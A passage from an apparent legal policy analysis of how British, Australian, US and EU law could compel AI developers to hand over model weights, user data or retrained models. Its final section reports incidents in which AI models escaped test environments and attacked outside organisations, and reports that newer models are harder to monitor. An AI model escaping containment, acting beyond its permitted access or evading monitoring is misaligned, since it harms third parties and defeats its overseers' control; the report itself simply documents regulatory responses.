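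Apple removed one feature and kept selling phones in Britain, but a developer whose weights were the target would have no equivalent feature to remove. Apple also needed more than a year and a half, and extensive press coverage, to establish officially that the notice existed. A developer with an unknown, unreleased model could not count on journalists to make secrecy pointless.

The secrecy also limited what Apple could tell the US government. Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson described the restrictions in a letter to the tribunal before the September hearing. Apple had told them that the British government allowed it to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but forbade it to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress. An American AI developer in the same position might need a British minister's permission to tell Congress that Britain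 wanted its most capable model.

### What can Australia order?

Parliament added Australia's equivalent powers to the Telecommunications Act 1997 in 2018, as Part 15. They apply to a "designated communications provider", which section 317C defines in a table of 15 categories. One covers anyone who provides an "electronic service" with at least one end-user in Australia. An electronic service can be anything that lets people access material over the internet, including a website. Another category covers anyone who develops, supplies or updates software that is likely to be used in connection with such a service. The Australian law therefore covers a chatbot company more clearly than the British one does, though no court has ruled on that either.

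Australian officials can use three instruments:

- A technical assistance request (section 317G) asks for voluntary help. A company that agrees gets protection from civil liability for what it does.
- A technical assistance notice (section 317L) compels a company to give help that it is already able to give. The head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence service, can issue one, and so can the chiefs of police forces and certain other agencies.
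- A technical capability notice (section 317T) can compel a company to build an ability that it lacks. The Attorney-General issues it, with the approval of the communications minister.

The two compulsory notices must serve national security or the investigation of serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The official issuing a notice must be satisfied that it is reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. Unlike in Britain, a judge does not have to approve the notice beforehand.

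Under section 317ZH, a notice has no effect if it would require the company to do something for which the agency needs a warrant or authorisation under other surveillance laws. An agency that wants to read a user's conversations with our chatbot therefore needs a warrant first, and can then use a notice to get help carrying it out.

Section 317E lists the kinds of technical help that officials can seek, including removing electronic protection that the provider applied, installing software, helping to test or develop a technology, modifying a service, and concealing that any of this has happened. If police were investigating someone who used the provider's chatbot to plan a crime, "modifying a service" could include changing the system prompt for that person's account. "Developing a technology" might include fine-tuning a model for an agency, but the agency would have to connect the work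 to its functions and to the investigation or threat that justified the notice.

The list also includes providing "technical information", which is the most obvious basis for demanding the weights. The government's explanatory memorandum for the 2018 bill gave source code as an example. If a company can be made to hand over the code that runs its service, it can arguably be made to hand over the weights too, since the code is useless without them. The developer could reply that technical information means information about how a product works, and that the weights are the product itself.

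A court might find it hard to choose between these readings. The developer could also argue that the request must relate to its covered activities, and that an unreleased model is not yet part of any service. That argument is weaker if the company is building the model for its chatbot, because the software category covers software "likely to be used" with a service.

The law's best-known limit, section 317ZG, bars any request or notice that would have the effect of making a provider build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection or stopping it from fixing one. A weakness is systemic if it affects a whole class of technology. Officials may seek a weakness that affects only a target's device or account, unless it is likely to endanger the security of other people's information. A technical capability notice also can't require a company to build a new ability to remove electronic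 protection.

This ban would stop Australia from ordering our developer to add a secret phrase that let police into any user's account. It would probably protect the model itself much less. The Act's definition of electronic protection includes encryption and authentication, and a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests does not closely resemble either. Copying the weights also does not weaken any encryption, though each extra copy gives thieves another target. The ban would help if the agency's demand required the developer to weaken the access controls around the weights for everyone.

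The Attorney-General must normally consult the company for at least 28 days before issuing a technical capability notice. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former senior judge, whose report the Attorney-General must consider but need not follow. It can also ask a court to review whether a notice is lawful, but not whether it is a good idea. In 2020 James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security laws, recommended that an independent tribunal, rather than agency heads and the Attorney-General, approve the compulsory notices.

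A company that disobeys a notice faces a civil penalty of up to 47,619 penalty units, which was about A$10 million when the law passed and has since increased with the value of a unit. The company has a defence if complying in another country would break that country's law, so an American export restriction on the model could protect our developer. Disclosing a notice without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The company normally complies on a "no profit, no loss" basis, but it is again unclear how to measure its loss when someone else has its weights.

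### Does section 702 still matter after its repeal?

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures for up to a year, and the government then sends directives to providers without needing a court order for each person. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

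Congress postponed section 702's April 2026 expiry by a few weeks but could not agree on a longer renewal, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Collection did not stop, because existing orders, authorisations and directives remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March the court reportedly approved a year of surveillance, which the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, calculates can continue until 17 March 2027.

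A company with a directive must therefore still obey it. The company can challenge the directive before the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it and hold the company in contempt if it refuses. The repeal does not give the company a strong new argument, because in 2008 the court held that directives under an earlier surveillance law survived that law's expiry. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail, although some lawmakers worried that companies might stop supplying intelligence while the courts considered them.

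It is less clear whether the government could now serve a directive on an AI developer that had never received one. The transition rule preserves directives "issued" before the repeal. It also preserves the authorisations under which officials issue them, so the government can reasonably argue that it can add a provider until March.

Supporters of section 702 have been trying to restore it before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. One bill would restore the law unchanged, while another would require a warrant to search for Americans' communications and would narrow the definition of a provider.

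That definition determines whether the law reaches our developer. It has long included telephone companies, email services and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. A chatbot is quite naturally described as a processing service. In 2024, after the surveillance courts had ruled that an unnamed company fell outside the definition, Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is used, or may be used, to carry or store communications. It made exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The new words remove most of the remaining doubt about our developer, and they also seem to cover the owner of a data centre where it rents space.

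A directive can require a provider to give the government the information, facilities or assistance it needs to collect a target's communications. For our developer, this could mean handing over a foreign user's prompts and answers, or building a connection that delivers them as they arrive. The government pays for the help at the prevailing rate. On any ordinary reading, the government could not use a directive to obtain the weights, because they are not a target's communications and copying them does not collect any. There is no published decision on this, but the inference is stronger than the ones about British and Australian law, which are worded much more loosely.

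### What can an American warrant obtain?

In an ordinary criminal investigation, American police would use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which lets them obtain the contents of a customer's communications from a provider if a judge finds probable cause and issues a warrant. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it described as the first known American warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal agents knew two prompts that a suspect had entered and wanted OpenAI to identify the account they came from.

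The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to disclose data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data is stored abroad. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland, and the Supreme Court then found the case moot. So our developer could not keep its users' conversations from an American court by moving the logs to Ireland.

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American companies. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. British police investigating a serious crime can therefore seek a suspect's chats from our developer without going through the American government, as long as they do not target Americans or people in the United States. Under the Act, these agreements can neither require companies to be able to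 decrypt data nor forbid such a requirement, so Britain had to rely on its own law to act against Apple.

These laws cover customers' communications and records about customers. A developer's own weights are neither, so a warrant to the developer under the Stored Communications Act would probably not reach them. But if the developer rents its servers, it is a customer of the cloud company, and the weights are a file it has uploaded. A warrant for the developer's cloud account might therefore include the weights, and a judge can forbid the cloud company from telling the developer about the warrant. The same reasoning applies to a business that fine-tunes a model and stores the result with the developer.

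Police could also get a conventional search warrant for the developer's premises. In either case they would need probable cause to believe that the weights were evidence of a crime, for instance because someone had stolen them or hidden malicious behaviour in them, so they could not get a warrant just because they wanted to use the model.

### Can an American judge order a developer to change a model?

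The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, fills gaps in federal courts' powers by letting them issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" and consistent with legal principles. Prosecutors have used it to make companies help carry out warrants.

The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had a court's permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The phone company gave the agents some technical information but refused to lease them the lines they needed to install the recording equipment unobtrusively. The Supreme Court upheld an order to help, for reasons that later courts have treated as a test:

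1. The company was not too far removed from the case, since the suspects were using its network.
2. The order did not place an unreasonable burden on the company. The work was simple, the company regularly used such equipment itself, and the government would pay.
3. The FBI could not do the job without the company's help.

The Court also found that the order was consistent with what Congress had intended when it wrote the surveillance laws.

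In February 2016 two judges applied this test to Apple and reached opposite results. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI had a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators try passcodes quickly, without the phone erasing itself. Apple could limit the software to that phone and keep it on its own premises. Apple objected that the task would take six to ten of its staff two to four weeks, that it would endanger other customers, and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech.

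In Brooklyn, prosecutors wanted Apple to unlock the phone of a man accused of drug offences. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order it. He reasoned that Congress had considered requiring companies like Apple to help in this way and had not done so, and that the courts should not use an old, general statute to impose the duty. He also thought Apple was too remote from the crime and the burden on it too great.

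Neither dispute produced a ruling from a higher court. The FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with an outside party's help, and the government withdrew its request. In Brooklyn, someone gave investigators the passcode. Decisions by magistrate judges do not bind other courts, so a judge dealing with an AI developer could follow either of these two.

Prosecutors could probably get modest technical help from our developer. If they had a warrant for a user's account, an order to export the conversations in a readable form would be much like the one in *New York Telephone*, while an order to train a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would be much closer to the one in the San Bernardino case. The developer could argue that the training would take skilled staff and computing time, that the resulting model would be dangerous if it leaked, and that it has a constitutional right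 not to create a model that says things it finds abhorrent. It could also argue that, unlike the phone company, it is not a regulated utility with a duty to serve everyone.

The All Writs Act only lets a court assist a case or warrant that is properly before it, so prosecutors seeking an order to deliver a model's weights would have to explain why carrying out the warrant requires a copy. They might succeed if investigators had to run the exact model to find out why it had helped someone commit a crime, although the developer could offer to let them run it on its own servers. An agency that wants the model for its own work has no case for the court to assist, so it would need a statute about supplying the government, such as the Defense Production Act.

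## Can the US Defense Production Act force a developer to supply or change a model?

The US government can almost certainly use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make an AI developer fill its orders before those of other customers, and the Act lets officials demand information about a model. It is much less clear whether the Act can force a developer to hand over weights or train a model it does not want to make. The Act's wording is broad enough for the government to try, but Congress wrote it to supply the Korean War, and no published ruling addresses whether it covers either demand.

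Officials can use the Act only to promote the "national defense". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), this currently includes military and energy production, homeland security, space, the protection of critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". The NSA could easily fit a request for a hacking model into that definition, but a tax office would find it much harder to justify a request for a chatbot to answer letters.

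### The Act's three powers

Title I of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4511) lets the president require companies to fill certain orders before all others. Agencies do this by placing a **rated order**, which the recipient must accept. A rated order can be a subcontract as well as a direct contract, according to *Priorities and Allocations* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing. So a defence contractor building a system around a developer's model could send the developer a rated order, even if the developer had never dealt with the government.

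The same section of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*, stops companies from avoiding priority by declining the contract. The president can require acceptance from "any person he finds to be capable" of doing the work. This power exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", so a developer could argue that the government can make it accept an order to put that order ahead of others, but not to get something for which there are no competing orders.

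The president can also decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, if he thinks this would promote the national defence. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has described the wording of this power as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". According to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the government used the power during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and officials have hardly used it since.

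Section 4555, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information from anyone if he considers it necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Officials can require reports, issue subpoenas, and inspect records and premises. The Act requires them to keep most of what they collect confidential.

### When can a company reject a rated order?

The Department of Commerce runs the priority system for most industrial goods and services. Its rules let a company reject a rated order on several grounds, as long as it does not discriminate among customers. Three of them, from section 700.13 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), matter most to an AI developer:

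1. The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
2. The order is for an item the company does not supply, or a service it does not perform.
3. The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold in that time, whichever is greater.

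The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also lets a developer reject a rated order from a contractor that makes the same item, which gives the developer some protection from its rivals. It cannot reject a government order on this ground.

These grounds for refusing an order apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If Commerce tells the developer to accept the order anyway, a developer that still objects has to argue that the Act itself does not authorise the demand.

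Companies have even less room to refuse allocation orders. With limited exceptions, a company must accept and comply with every one it receives, and it cannot discriminate against them by, for example, charging higher prices (eCFR, *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*). However, Commerce's rules state a policy of using allocation only when supply is too short to meet defence needs through rated orders, or when rated orders would severely disrupt the civilian economy, so allocation is poorly suited to a dispute over contract terms.

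Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime. The maximum fine is $10,000, which is trivial for a large AI company, but the maximum prison sentence is a year. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that defied the court would be in contempt. Unlike the British law on notices, Title I does not forbid the company to talk about the order, though a classified contract might.

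A company can ask the Commerce Department for an exception, but it has to keep complying while it waits. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks a developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get. That plan is sensible for a service, which the company can switch off if it wins, but bad for weights, because the government would have its copy before the court ruled.

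### Faster service

When computing power is short, an agency that already buys access to a model may have to wait, or the developer may limit how many queries it can send. A rated order would put the agency's queries first. Rozenshtein calls this kind of prioritisation the Act's workhorse, and notes that agencies regularly use it for defence purchases, including software and IT services.

The developer would have no good ground for rejecting such an order, since it already sells the service and the agency accepts its terms. It could also put a priority rating on its own orders for the computing power it needs, which would move it ahead of other firms at its cloud provider. The developer's other customers might suffer, but the Act protects a company from liability for damages caused by complying with an order.

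All the agency gets this way is query access, on the same conditions as everyone else.

### The same service without usage restrictions

Developers usually attach a usage policy to their service, and some policies forbid uses that a military customer may want. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company with the Act, probably to get such terms removed.

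The legal dispute is about whether the service without the developer's usage policy is the same product as the service with it. The government would argue that it is, because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the contract differs. The developer would reply that its restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers no customer an unrestricted version. If a court agreed with the developer, it would treat the government's demand as one for a new product, and it is doubtful that the Act covers new products.

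The rules on rated orders favour the developer. A usage policy that applies to every customer looks like a regularly established term of sale, so the developer could reject an order from an agency that would not accept the policy, at least until Commerce directed otherwise. The government might have a stronger case under the allocation power, because the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses, possibly including that no usage policy applies.

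Bullock does not think either side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open but thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government. That seems right as a reading of the statute, but he gives less weight to Commerce's own allocation policy, which assumes a shortage. The Pentagon's complaint was about what it could do with the model, and more computing power would not have resolved it. Commerce could change the policy, but until it did, the developer could ask a court to make the department follow it.

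Even if the agency won completely, it might not get what it wanted, because removing the usage policy would leave in place the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

### A copy of the weights

A developer that has never delivered weights to a customer could reject a rated order for them on the ground that it does not supply them. If the order were for an unreleased model that only the developer's own staff use, the third ground for rejection would fit almost exactly.

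Some developers have weakened this defence through their own dealings. OpenAI, for instance, put its o3 model on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, so it would struggle to claim that it never supplies copies to the government. It could still say that one arrangement for one model does not oblige it to deliver another model, or an unsealed copy that the agency may alter. The rule about past sales makes sense for a factory that sold 200 spare engines over two years and must now accept rated orders for up to 200, but it is hard to apply to a file, which the company produces once and can then copy at almost no cost.

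The government also has some decent arguments. Commerce can override a developer's grounds for rejecting an order. The Act defines "materials" to include products and technical information ancillary to their use. And a developer cannot claim that it is unable to fill the order, since copying a file is easy.

The developer's best reply is probably that the Act's priority and allocation powers are meant to decide who gets something first, or how much each buyer gets, when there is not enough for everyone. Giving one customer a copy of a model's weights does not leave another without them. An agency that demands the weights is also not moving ahead of other buyers, because there are none. On this view, the agency wants to acquire a new kind of asset, and it needs a law about taking property and paying for it.

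If a developer already delivers sealed copies of a model to government networks, a rated order for one more copy on the usual terms would have a fair chance of being upheld in court. An order for an unsealed copy of a model that nobody has ever bought would need both a direction from Commerce and a judge willing to read the Act very broadly.

### A retrained model

An order to retrain a model would require the developer to do work as well as supply a product. The main statutory question is whether the Act can force a company to make something it does not ordinarily make. Baker reports that some federal bodies, including the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster-relief agency, FEMA, think it can. He thinks the text does not go that far, and that such a duty, if Congress had meant to impose it, "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

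The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Retraining a model for military use could count as such development. The statute also refers to whoever is "capable" of performing the order, without limiting this to companies that already sell the item.

The rule on rated orders mostly supports Baker, because it lets a company refuse a service it does not perform. Its protection depends on what else the developer sells. A firm that has never fine-tuned a model for a customer has a strong case for refusing. OpenAI, which has made a special version of GPT-5.4 for cyber-security work, would have to argue that training a model to defend networks is a different service from training one to attack them.

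Section 4511 does not apply to employment contracts, so the government can give an order to the company but cannot use this power to make a particular engineer stay and carry it out. If the few people who knew how to do the work resigned in protest, the company might no longer be able to comply.

#### The major-questions objection

Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear wording from Congress before they read an old or vague statute as giving the government power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's recent decision against the Trump administration's emergency tariffs as an example. A developer could argue that control over what advanced AI models will and won't do is such a matter, and that the Act's few words about services and conditions, written decades before these models existed, do not give the president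 that control.

The government could reply that Congress wrote this Act to let presidents direct private industry, so compelling a company is hardly an unexpected use of it. It could add that one order to one company is minor compared with tariffs on most US imports. Rozenshtein accepts the first point but thinks the government's position weakens the further a demand moves from priority access to existing products. On his view, the doctrine would hardly hinder an order for faster service but would be a serious obstacle to an order to retrain a model.

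The closest precedents are the two Apple cases of 2016. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act because it expressly grants a power to compel, unlike the All Writs Act, which the government relied on in those cases. But a judge who shared Baker's reading could still follow the Brooklyn decision and refuse to order retraining.

#### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents the government from forcing people to express views they reject. If a developer's decisions about how its model should answer are editorial choices, an order to remove the model's objections to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance might compel the company to speak against its own values. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some of the ways social media companies select and arrange posts are protected expression,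 though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The developer could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites whose message she disagreed with.

The government's best precedent may be *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools did not want to host military recruiters because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members. The Court held that requiring the schools to host them did not compel the schools to speak, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. A model that runs on a classified network and answers only government staff is unlikely to mislead anyone about what its developer believes. The government could also argue that it wants a working tool, and that a model that picks out targets on request is performing a function, not expressing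 an opinion.

This objection would be strongest against an order that required the developer's own staff to write new training material, because they would have to compose answers the company finds abhorrent. It is much weaker against an order that only removes a usage policy, since the company would not have to create anything. An order for the weights falls between these but closer to the second, because the developer would be handing over work it had already done.

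### A report on training and security

The government has already used the Act to demand information about AI. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, the most powerful models. Until Commerce set a different threshold, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data. The companies had to report on:

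- their training plans, and how they would protect the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how much power they had.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Companies carrying out such a training run, or expecting to within six months, would have had to notify the department every quarter and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The rule never took effect because Commerce had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

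The 2023 order and the proposed rule called for information about model weights and did not require anyone to deliver the weights. A company had to report who held its weights and how it protected them. People sometimes wrongly describe the order as giving the government access to weights.

Rozenshtein points out that Biden's order makes it harder for a developer to claim that the Act has nothing to do with AI. But the order relied on Title VII, so it only weakly supports using Title I to make a developer supply or change a model. Republicans criticised even the order's reporting duty as overreach.

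Officials would probably find it hard to justify using the information power to demand a working copy of a model's weights. Weights are literally information, and section 4555 covers inspections of a company's property as well as its records. But officials may collect only what they need to enforce or administer the Act, which normally means finding out what an industry can produce. They might have a reason to check that the weights exist and that the company stores them securely, but they would probably not need a working copy for that. Demanding one would look like an attempt to get around the limits in Title I.

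A developer could similarly argue that it should not have to report safety tests because they have little to do with industrial capacity. This argument is weaker, because the government can reasonably want to know whether a model is reliable before planning to use it for defence. The penalty for refusing to provide information is currently a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

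### Are these powers still in force?

The Defense Production Act's powers are in force, but only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. The Act has always needed regular renewal. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap budget law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, then extended it again. Section 2004 of that law, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and changes nothing else in the Act. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*), and the president signed it on 2 September.

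This is why President Trump could still invoke the Act on 22 October, when he used it to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). The spending falls under the part of the Act that lets the government pay companies to produce more, so it is not a precedent for ordering a company to sell something.

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950 and will probably do so again, but it sometimes misses the deadline. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again from October to November 2025. A few provisions never expire, including the one that protects companies from liability for complying, but none of those lets officials place a rated order or demand a report. However, section 4555 says that the power it grants to collect information lasts for two years after the Act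 ceases to be in effect. Officials might rely on this to keep collecting information during a lapse, but a company could object that the expiry date applies to section 4555 too.

### What would H.R. 7688 change?

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and rewrite parts of Title I. The reported text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), deletes "or appropriate" from the main power, so the president would have to consider an order necessary for national defence. This might help a developer if the agency could buy a similar model from a competitor. But the president would still decide what was necessary, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions.

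The bill also adds an emergency test, but the government probably would not need an emergency to order one developer to supply one agency. The test appears in a subsection about controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", and such an order would not do that. The Congressional Research Service describes the test more broadly, as a condition on the use of Title I's priority powers that would require a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency.

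Other changes would favour the government. The maximum fines for disobeying a Title I order and for refusing to provide information would both rise to $100,000. The bill would also let the agencies that exercise these powers waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies. If an AI model counted as a critical technology, an agency might be able to set aside the rules that let companies reject rated orders. The bill's changes to Title I do not settle whether a company must make a product it does not ordinarily supply.

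The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published the same changes to Title I among the amendments that members had filed to the annual defence bill. Nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by 13 August, and Congress left these changes out when it extended the Act in September.

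## What access do safety regulators and voluntary testing programmes get?

The European Union can order a developer to give inspectors access to its model, including the weights, and can fine it heavily for refusing. American and British testers need the developer's consent, and the public evidence suggests they mostly get query access with some safeguards switched off. But the US government has other powers over developers, which may make it hard for them to refuse.

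All these officials want access so they can judge whether a model is dangerous. None of the published rules gives testers a right to keep a model and put it to use, so an intelligence agency that wanted a model for its own work would have to get it some other way.

### What can the EU ask to see?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. As 高 (2026) points out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Act also covers companies outside the EU that supply the European market. An American developer whose chatbot is on sale in Europe therefore has to answer to the AI Office.

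The Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask for the documentation the Act already makes developers keep, plus anything else it needs to assess whether they comply. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also ask it to send a request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.

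Access to the model itself takes more steps, which the European Commission's *Article 92* sets out:

1. The AI Office needs a reason to evaluate the model. Either the information it gathered under article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU from one of the most capable models. An alert from the scientific panel can prompt such an investigation.
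2. It consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board has no veto.
3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but it can skip this step.
4. The Commission requests access, stating its legal basis and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

No judge has to approve an article 92 request in advance. Unlike a British technical capability notice, the request carries no general ban on telling others about it. Neither article 92 nor its implementing rules provide for paying the developer.

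### Can the Commission get the weights?

Article 92 allows access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but doesn't mention weights. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), do mention them. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

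Under these rules, testers may be given the source code, the weights, internal access, and access to the model's hosting infrastructure. They may also be able to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and it can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil the tests. The developer must remove any technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and these could well include safety filters.

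The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers did. In any test run on a company's own servers, the company can see the questions. Switching off logging only partly solves this problem, because the Commission would have to trust the developer to have done it.

It is less clear whether "access to model weights" includes taking a copy. A developer could let inspectors run tests on the weights in a secure room, on its own machines, and argue that this is enough because the rules require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission could reply that its tests are not confidential while the developer controls the hardware. The wording allows either reading, but the developer seems to have the better argument in most cases, since inspectors can do nearly any safety test without taking a copy.

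A developer might also make the weaker argument that the Commission went too far by adding weights where the Act names only source code, since implementing rules can fill in the details of an EU law but can't extend it. However, "further appropriate technical means" is an open-ended phrase, and the Act gives source code as just one example. Source code without weights would also be nearly useless for finding out how a model behaves.

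The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they have shared owners, managers or staff with an AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. It must also assess their information security before appointing them. The developer can object that an expert is not independent or not qualified, but it can't choose a different one.

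### What does refusal cost in the EU?

Refusing access is an offence even if the model turns out to be safe. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in annual sales could be fined €1.2 billion, whereas a Chinese company that refuses to give data to the police risks a fine of about $74,000.

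The Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer before it imposes a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Going to court does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so a developer that wanted to keep its weights private during the case would need to persuade the judges to order a suspension.

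In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest. Such measures could put more pressure on a developer than a fine imposed years later.

### What can national inspectors see?

National authorities supervise many of the AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to a system's documentation and to the data sets its provider used for training, validation and testing, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article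 does not mention weights.

These duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system, which may not have built the model inside it. A software firm that sells a hiring tool based on someone else's model can show an inspector its own data but not the data used to develop the model, because the firm never had that data.

National inspectors will probably make little use of the source-code power for some time. The EU has postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which body would be their main contact, though the deadline was August 2025. The Commission is also preparing to enforce the Act against some AI systems itself. In November the Future of Life Institute commented on the draft procedures for this in its *Feedback on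 the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

### How has the Commission used its powers?

The Commission has asked for a good deal of information since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but there is no public sign that it has ordered access to a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It called each one a "Simple request for information" and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cyber-security, safety and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September.

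A second round followed two incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews story.

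The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the answers do not let the AI Office judge whether the companies complied, the office will have met the first condition for an evaluation under article 92.

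On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Such proceedings can end in a fine without anyone inspecting a model.

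The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If the exemption applies to a model that only the developer's staff use, the AI Office can't inspect that model until the company prepares to sell it, and the company may have been running it for months by then.

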